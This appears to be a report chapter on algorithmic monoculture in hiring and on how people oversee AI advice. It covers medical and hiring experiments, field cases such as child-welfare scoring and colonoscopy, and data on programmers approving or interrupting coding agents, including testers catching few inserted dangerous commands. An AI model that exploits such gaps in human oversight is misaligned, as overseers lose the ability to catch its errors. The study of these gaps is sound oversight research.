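*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled firms choosing between their own less accurate rankings of candidates and a more accurate one that other firms also used. A firm that considered only its own accuracy would choose the shared ranking, but it would then make the same mistakes as the other firms using it.

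Suppose four employers each reject 40% of applicants, and Leila, a typical applicant, applies to all four. If they judge her independently, her chance of four rejections is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 2.6%. If all four use the same model with the same cut-off, one low score gets her rejected by all of them, so her chance is 40%. Among 1,000 such applicants, about 26 would be rejected by all four employers in the first case and 400 in the second. Each employer rejects 400 people in both cases, so its own figures don't show the difference.

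*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) was the first study of such effects to use real decisions from one supplier across many employers. The supplier, pymetrics, had applicants play online games and used the results to decide whether to recommend them. The data cover about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Different companies shared 42 of the models. Even where the models differed, applicants failed repeatedly more often than chance would predict. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation.

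The researchers also ran a sample of applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But applicants would have needed to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

Some of this repetition may be justified, because a person who lacks a useful skill could reasonably fail several tests of it. Bommasani and colleagues did not examine whether the games predict performance at work. They contrast their results with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American firms and found that repeated rejection was no more common than expected by chance. But those applications were designed to be about equally attractive, so there was little reason for the same ones to fail everywhere. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much of the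 repetition comes from employers sharing a supplier.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises another objection. If firms hire in turn from one shared ranking, the first takes the top candidate and the next takes the best who remains, so rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all. The same number of people get jobs, though they may be different people. This objection is good where firms fill posts from a ranking, but weaker where a model applies a fixed cut-off, because Leila falls below it and never reaches the list employers choose from.

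Pooling data can hide harm too. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.9. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, almost 11% of those with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. Regulators therefore need figures for each position as well as figures that track applicants across employers.

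Dependence on a few suppliers makes shared errors more likely. By May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies used algorithms from one hiring firm, HireVue. One reason, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), is that few organisations can afford to build their own systems. Market shares may understate the problem, since competing products can rest on the same underlying model or training data. An employer that switches suppliers to avoid a fault could therefore find the same fault in the new product. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that sharing such components also makes the same people fail more often.

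### What a deployer can do, and what it can't

Without anyone else's permission, a deployer can use an exposure index to decide which of its jobs to examine first, but not to predict how many it will cut. It can also compare its own junior hiring with the trends in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which follows employment by AI exposure and experience. It can ask its supplier whether other employers use the same model and cut-off, and have people read a random sample of rejected applications.

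Other decisions are beyond a single organisation. An accounting firm cannot maintain the supply of accountants by itself, but employers and unions could agree on an industry-wide number of trainee places and share the cost. Only governments can pay for retraining on a large scale or give statistical offices the power to link records as Denmark does. Finding people whom a shared model rejects everywhere requires matching applicants across employers. The model's supplier can do this for its own customers but has little reason to publish the result, so a regulator should be able to demand it.

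In its 2017 opinion, the EESC asked the EU, national governments, employers and unions to work out together which sectors AI would affect, how much and how soon. The ILO's index can provide a first draft of this assessment, and Gmyrek and colleagues suggest combining it with national data as a basis for talks between employers and workers. Records of when each employer adopted AI and which vacancies it then left unfilled are mostly missing. Employers have this information, and unions could negotiate its disclosure in their agreements on new technology.

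## Experiments on people who oversee AI

The earlier benefit office example assumed that reviewers overturned 60% or 20% of the fraud model's wrong flags. Researchers have measured such rates in experiments, mostly with people who see an AI system's advice and then make the final decision.

### How the experiments work

The standard design compares decisions on the same cases made by people alone, by the AI alone, and by people who have seen the AI's answer. Some researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI's answer. Others have each participant decide once before seeing it and once after.

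The simplest outcome to measure is accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, but overseers who behave very differently can be equally accurate. Suppose software answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. An overseer who accepts every answer scores 80. An overseer who rejects 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 15 of the 80 right ones also scores 80, but would be much more useful if the software failed badly.

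Researchers count how often people accept wrong advice, as automation bias would lead them to do, and how often they reject correct advice. The tendency to reject correct advice because it comes from a machine is called *algorithm aversion*. Someone who becomes warier of software in general will accept less wrong advice but also reject more correct advice. A remedy improves oversight only if it helps people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice.

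The right comparison depends on the question. To learn whether diagnostic software helps its doctors, a hospital should compare doctors who use it with doctors who don't. If the hospital wants to know whether doctors improve on the software's own diagnoses, it should compare doctors who use the software with the software alone.

### People, software and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of individual scores. If that spread is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

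People working with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The results varied so much between experiments that this average predicts little about any particular workplace.

Much of the variation depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost accuracy when people had to choose between fixed options, and seemed to gain when people created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance.

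One set of experiments in the meta-analysis used software that was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People who could identify birds in photographs with 81% accuracy reached 90% with its help. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the software, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. If so, overseers add the most accuracy where they are better at the task than the software, but that is also where an organisation has the least reason to buy it, except to save money.

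Most of those experiments predate the spread of language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same researchers published in October 2026, covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the update found the same pattern as the earlier analysis in an almost entirely different set of studies.

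Trials with doctors mostly fit this pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested whether access to a language model improved the diagnoses of 50 doctors (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the doctors' scores and the model's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues customised GPT-4 to compare its diagnosis with the doctor's and discuss the differences (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025). Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions before and after seeing answers from CORA, an assistant that cites medical sources (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026).

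| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Diagnosis, Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| Diagnosis, Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Dermatology, Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | about 87% |

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the gap between doctors with AI and AI alone could be due to chance. (Their abstract gives the AI's score as 90%.) The last figure in the table follows from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report.

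Those counts also show how the doctors did worse than the software. Across 736 decisions, they corrected roughly 30 of CORA's mistakes but gave wrong final answers in more than 60 cases where CORA was right. They were in the same position as the checker described earlier after the software had improved. But they gave 87 more right answers with CORA than without it, so a hospital that has ruled out letting software decide alone would have good reason to give it to these doctors.

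### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

Lawmakers expect human overseers to prevent discrimination as well as improve accuracy, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do prevent it. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants, so that the decisions would have real consequences.

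Applicants in the hiring version had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. Applicants in the lending version decided how much they would pay back if a lender gave them 100 points, which would grow to 300. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly.

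Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no advice, 474 saw grades from the fair model and 477 saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who solved more sums or repaid more.

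The overseers made little use of either model. Even when a model most strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The official summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) stresses that overseers were just as likely to follow one model as the other, which is true but could suggest that they followed both closely.

Ignoring the advice cost participants money. Without advice, the hiring professionals picked applicants who solved 59 sums on average, no better than a random choice. With advice from either model, the average was 60. If they had followed every recommendation, it would have been 61 with the fair model and 65 with the generic one. Lenders lost out in a similar way. The models' advantage may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers had no separate data to test them on.

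Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Professionals without advice tended to favour women, and this preference disappeared with the fair model. The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* says the generic model turned the preference into discrimination against women. The detailed analysis in the researchers' full report is more cautious. It found that the generic model reduced the overall preference for women and that a bias against women appeared among male professionals. The generic model also made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and this effect was stronger among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias without it.

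The fair model did not remove the overseers' own biases. German professionals were as biased against Italian applicants with it as without it. Gaudeul and colleagues had also worried that accurate, neutral advice might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. An employer who prefers men, but would hire a much better woman, sometimes hires a woman who is only slightly better because he overestimates her. With exact scores, he would choose the man. Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign of more precise discrimination, since the professionals' preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI.

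Professionals who were given the generic model rated it as highly for fairness as the others rated the fair model, even though the researchers had told them that it used gender and nationality. The professionals' reports of how much they had relied on a model were also unrelated to their choices. An organisation therefore can't find out how well its oversight works by asking the overseers.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described what guided them. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They thought they were better than software at judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities, such as how someone came across in an interview. They wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

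Evidence from thirteen volunteers is weak, especially as the experiment had shown that the professionals had little insight into their own choices. But if overseers do put their employer's interests first, many would lack the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary. They might correct a model that costs the company money but leave alone one that discriminates in the same way the company already does.

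### Doctors who receive faulty advice

While the recruiters and bankers mostly erred by ignoring good advice, the larger danger in several medical experiments was that doctors followed bad advice. Before language models were common, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

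A randomised trial in Pakistan tested the same problem with ChatGPT between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that taught them to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

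Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Faulty advice also made doctors about 18 percentage points less likely to put the right diagnosis first. If the drop in reasoning scores came entirely from the three altered cases, scores fell by about 28 points in each of them.

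The trial did not include doctors who worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* discusses another experiment, which suggests that it is. In that simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, wrong recommendations pushed accuracy below what people achieved unaided.

The dermatologists who used CORA saw mistakes it had made itself, not planted ones, and they were more discerning. When a doctor had first answered correctly and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%) and gave it up in the other 17. When the doctor had been wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time.

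Nobody has established why the recruiters resisted advice that doctors would probably have followed. One likely reason is that recruiters trust their own judgement of people, whereas a doctor who is unsure about a rare disease welcomes a suggestion. The form of the advice may also matter. The recruiters saw a table of plus and minus signs, while a language model can present a mistaken diagnosis in fluent, plausible prose. Whatever the reason, an employer cannot use one profession's results to predict whether its own overseers will be too trusting or too suspicious.

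### Warnings and displays of uncertainty

Warning doctors about the specific case they were assessing produced one of the clearest gains. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of ChatGPT's recommendations again contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged scores from three other language models.

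Doctors with these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the two additions together, so the lights may not account for the whole gain. The remedy also requires three more models to rate every recommendation. If those models have the same weakness as the one they are checking, they could give a dangerous answer a green light, and nobody knows how often doctors would then catch it.

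General warnings have worked less well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment with 400 people that tested three changes to a language model's answers: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was least certain about, and advice that only implied the answer. Each made people less likely to accept wrong advice in at least some settings, but people generally did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. Some became more confident after relying on the model badly. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research showing that hedged wording such as "I'm not sure, but" also makes people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depends on the phrasing.

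The difference makes sense, because a disclaimer on every answer gives the overseer no reason to doubt one answer more than another. The traffic light's rating changed from case to case and came from models other than the one giving the advice.

### Explanations and sources

AI explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence on them is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 update, studies in which the AI gave explanations found larger gains over people working alone, but those studies may have differed in other ways.

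Explanations seem to help when they make the answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice only when checking took less effort than solving the task. A benefit officer can verify "The letter on page 3 gives a different address" in a few seconds. "This claimant resembles past fraudsters" sounds like a reason but gives her nothing to look up. Explanations may also come from the same faulty process as the answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that when Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased recommendations, visual explanations did not eliminate the damage.

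Citing sources should make an AI's answers easier to check, but the CORA trial shows that it can also mislead people. Doctors who had initially been wrong adopted CORA's correct answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one of its sources supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had initially been right kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support CORA's answer, and in 23 of 25 cases otherwise.

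These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers appeared to have support, so some doctors may have read a source generously because they already leaned towards the answer. In another experiment summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, people accepted fewer wrong answers when citations were provided, whereas explanations alone led them to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Citations probably help readers reject a wrong answer when they can see that the source doesn't support it, but mislead them when the source only appears to support it.

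### Deciding first, training, time and accountability

Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is one kind of *cognitive forcing*, which covers measures that interrupt automatic acceptance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists cognitive forcing among the measures with a positive effect. It lists several kinds of explanation, and displays of the AI's uncertainty, as having no positive effect. But *AI Watchdog* reports that three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

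The trial by Everett and colleagues directly compared showing doctors the AI's opinion before and after they gave their own answer. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. Doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others. The time difference grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

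This result does not refute the case for deciding first. The AI in this trial was usually better than the doctors, so anything that made them keep their own answers was likely to lower their scores. The researchers also planted no errors, which deciding first is meant to catch. They noticed that the AI's supposedly independent opinion seemed to borrow from the doctor's when the AI was given the doctor's opinion before answering. Anyone who wants two separate opinions should therefore have the AI answer before it sees the human's.

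There is less evidence on training. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still scored 14 points lower when given faulty advice, so such a course does not guarantee that doctors will catch errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped. Long experience, which a course cannot supply, partly protected the radiologists.

None of the trials described here tested the effect of more time alone. *AI Consilium* reports a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patients' treatment than doctors without it but also took longer, so the extra time may explain part of the gain. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring software, found that how intensively people verified the software's recommendations affected the quality of their decisions. An overseer with ten minutes per file would therefore plausibly do better than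 one with two, provided that she spends the time checking.

Accountability is the least tested of these remedies. *Check the box!* offers some early evidence that how an organisation sets up the work matters as well as the software's design. This doesn't show that people check better when they have to answer for their mistakes. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had money at stake and still chose no better than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, who found that people do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, perhaps because they shift the responsibility to whoever told them to use it.

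Another approach is to have people and software handle different parts of a task instead of answering the same question. In *AutoAnalysis*, studies that divided the work this way found that people and software together did better than people alone, and better than whichever of the two did best alone. This does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, but it fits what the interviewed recruiters wanted. For example, software could check whether applicants have the required qualifications, and a recruiter could judge the interviews without seeing the software's grades.

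### Short tasks, small stakes and planted errors

These experiments last about an hour. The doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six invented patients, and the hiring professionals earned about €6 each on average. An overseer who checks similar files every day for a year may grow bored and inattentive, or learn which mistakes the software tends to make. A doctor with a real patient can examine her again or order a test, but may be rushed because other patients are waiting.

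Planted errors are also far more common than most real ones. If faulty advice lowers a doctor's score by 28 points on each case it affects, errors in half the cases lower the average by 14 points, while errors in one case out of 50 would lower it by about half a point. The average harm in practice could therefore be much smaller than in the trial. But each error could be more dangerous, because people who have seen the software succeed 49 times have less reason to check the fiftieth answer. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) makes this point about medical language models, whose high accuracy can make doctors more likely to miss the errors that remain.

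The Joint Research Centre's design also removed one of the main reasons for having a human check, because the researchers deliberately gave the models only information that the professionals could see too. Real recruiters may know that a candidate's low interview score came from a bad phone line, or that last year's top-rated applicant resigned within a week. Where overseers have such knowledge, they could add more than this experiment suggests. To benefit from it, an organisation should ask them to look for information the software lacks rather than repeat its calculation.

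*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, looked for signs that specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. A classification program could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and there was no significant difference in their diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a serious mistake, because the analysis didn't test their response to one.

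### From single cases to the choice of a system

Participants in these experiments could accept or reject individual pieces of advice, but they could not replace the software, change its design or end its use for everyone. Their mistakes are evidence about the human in the loop, but much weaker evidence about human command, which includes the power to do all three.

The Joint Research Centre's results illustrate why that power matters. Professionals with the fair model chose differently from those with the generic one, although neither group followed the advice closely. The difference came from the researchers' earlier decision to leave gender and nationality out of one model. An individual recruiter, however careful, could not have had the same effect on the other recruiters' choices.

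People who choose which systems to use can also draw on evidence that people overseeing single cases lack. A hospital manager who has compared doctors, software and both together can pick the best arrangement for each kind of case, and can repeat the comparison when the supplier updates the model. She has weeks rather than minutes to decide, and she sees hundreds of results. If the comparison favours letting the software decide some routine cases alone, she can choose that arrangement and still be in command.

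These experiments did not test whether managers choose well, and a manager may trust a supplier's demonstration as readily as a doctor trusts a fluent diagnosis. The results also count directly against the common choice to deploy a risky system on the assumption that its users will catch the mistakes. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to make such checking possible, but an organisation still has to find out whether its own staff can do it.

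An organization could test its human overseers by mixing some cases with known answers into their normal work and counting how many wrong outputs they correct and how many right ones they overturn. It should also compare the final decisions for different groups of applicants. A manager who asked the professionals in Italy and Germany for their impressions would have concluded that the two models were equally fair.

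## Observation of overseers at work

Researchers can't plant errors in real reports of child abuse to see whether staff notice them, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally created a similar test. The staff handled it better than participants in many laboratory experiments have handled faulty advice.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Workers at the county's hotline decide whether a report of neglect or mistreatment should be investigated. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns hundreds of items in public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation. A worker could still close it, but only with a supervisor's approval.

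Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so some of the scores it displayed were too low and others too high. Most of the errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen up to December 2017.

The workers paid attention to the tool but did not follow it blindly. Before it existed, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because social workers took on more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

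Workers were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases marked as mandatory. Below the highest scores, they investigated families whose scores were too high about as often as families whose scores were correct.

The result was good partly because the workers had their own information. They heard the call and could open the records, which still contained the correct figures. The Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment removed this advantage by design. The workers had also learned to assess families before the tool was introduced, and they had time to look at the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the tool displayed only a number. A summary of the family's history might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers not to open the file.

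The fault was also easy to catch, because it made the score conflict with facts the workers could look up. If the data had been right but the model had given too much weight to, say, past use of public services, no record would have contradicted the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured whether workers could make up for bad data, not whether they could notice that a model is unfair.

The workers corrected many individual scores but did not uncover the fault behind them. Finding it required someone to look across cases. A weekly list of low-scoring families whom workers had chosen to investigate might have led an engineer to the zeros. An organisation loses this information if it treats overrides only as decisions about single files.

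### Judges who follow the score for some defendants

Overrides can also make a system less fair. Many American courts give judges a risk score to help them decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Reformers expected these scores to reduce jailing sharply. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies that found a much smaller reduction or none, largely because some judges followed the scores far more than others.

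Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail in Kentucky found that the racial gap widened after judges began to receive scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. Judges also overrode ratings of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the tool added to racial disparities.

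Another study they describe used mistakes people had made in preparing sentencing recommendations in Maryland. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. They could have noticed only the harsh mistakes, or they could equally have noticed none and simply preferred shorter sentences.

A court therefore cannot learn much from its override rate alone. It also needs to know whether the overridden scores were wrong, and whether its judges give some defendants the benefit of the doubt more readily than others.

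### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The hotline workers could catch wrong scores partly because they had done the job without scores before. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not know whether people hired later would do as well. Experienced staff may also lose the ability to work unaided once they have software to rely on. The best-known evidence for this comes from Poland.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The doctor has to oversee the software by dismissing false marks and finding whatever it misses. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

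Four Polish clinics introduced such software in late 2021 for a randomised trial, which switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

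The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so something other than AI could explain the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. But Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The additional patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture.

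The detection rate with AI makes this explanation more plausible. When the doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months before. Yet AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average in 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. Either the patients had changed, or the doctors had become less attentive even with the software running.

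If AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and people don't lose skills built over that long in three months. They also still did nearly half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on the software left doctors less motivated and focused when it was off. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. It would also mean that regular practice without AI is not enough to protect patients, because these doctors were already getting it.

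### The follow-up in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested the question more directly. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth, not always an adenoma) at least 5 mm across.

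| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

This is reassuring, but it does not rule out the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop of about 5 points. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Norwegian measure also ignores the smallest growths, which a less attentive doctor would probably miss first. And the Norwegian doctors knew the software had been permanently removed, whereas the Polish doctors had it on some days and not on others.

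A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single centre found no decline either. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors who already had high detection rates improved in examinations without AI. However, the study team included developers of the software. Okumura's group wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, patients and method to support firm conclusions. That seems right, and the Polish result is a good reason to look for a loss of skill but not evidence that AI generally causes one.

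Even if doctors who perform colonoscopies turn out not to lose skill by using AI, overseers elsewhere may still lose the skill they need to check a system that is usually right. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch what the software misses should therefore keep measuring how well they detect problems without it.

Observation of overseers at work will have to measure whole departments. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 examinations per phase in each group of doctors to reliably detect a change of 5 points. Most of their doctors did only about 100 to 300 per phase, so a real decline in one person would be hard to distinguish from chance.

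### Programmers who review agents' code

Most of the field data on people who oversee agents comes from programming, where software records every approval.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to publicly available software. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, and they wrote about a fifth fewer comments per review. Approval of code written by humans did not rise over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

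Yu and colleagues think this looks more like habit than justified trust, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. That is weak evidence, since someone who approves a change usually has less to criticise in it. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and all the main agents received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, which they acknowledge is a crucial gap. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), looked for signs of habituation in the wording of comments, but half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, which leaves little to analyse.

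### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used it in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

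Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.) Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they change how they oversee the agent, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible but not proven. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing permission, while a user who has turned approvals off can only interrupt. Turning approvals off could therefore raise interruptions somewhat even if people paid no more attention. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), but another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was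 slow, stuck or doing too much. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

Suppose two programmers turn off approvals for an agent. One keeps its activity on a second screen, has limited it to a test copy of the software and reads every change before release. The other goes to lunch, then releases the agent's work without checking it. Their approval records would be identical, and if the agent makes no mistake that day, neither programmer interrupts it. To tell them apart, their employer would need to know what happens when the agent makes a mistake and how long each programmer takes to notice.

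A high approval rate is just as ambiguous. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. But most requests are for harmless routine commands. If only one in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. An experiment in the same article gives better evidence of inattention. Its 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that researchers had inserted.

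Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents before starting work. Many of these rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people read plans and disagree with them. This fits the Singapore Consensus's advice to have people decide at points chosen in advance, and suggests that the presentation of a plan is a good point to choose.

People also divide decisions in this way without a rule. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which users made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users who knew the subject well delegated more: the agent took about 12 actions per instruction from them, compared with 5 for novices. When a session ran into errors, novices gave up without having produced any code 19% of the time, compared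 with 5–7% for everyone else. An AI model judged each user's expertise from the conversation, partly by whether the user corrected the agent, so the ratings are not independent of how the session went. Still, the findings are evidence that delegating a lot is not the same as neglect, at least for people who know the work.

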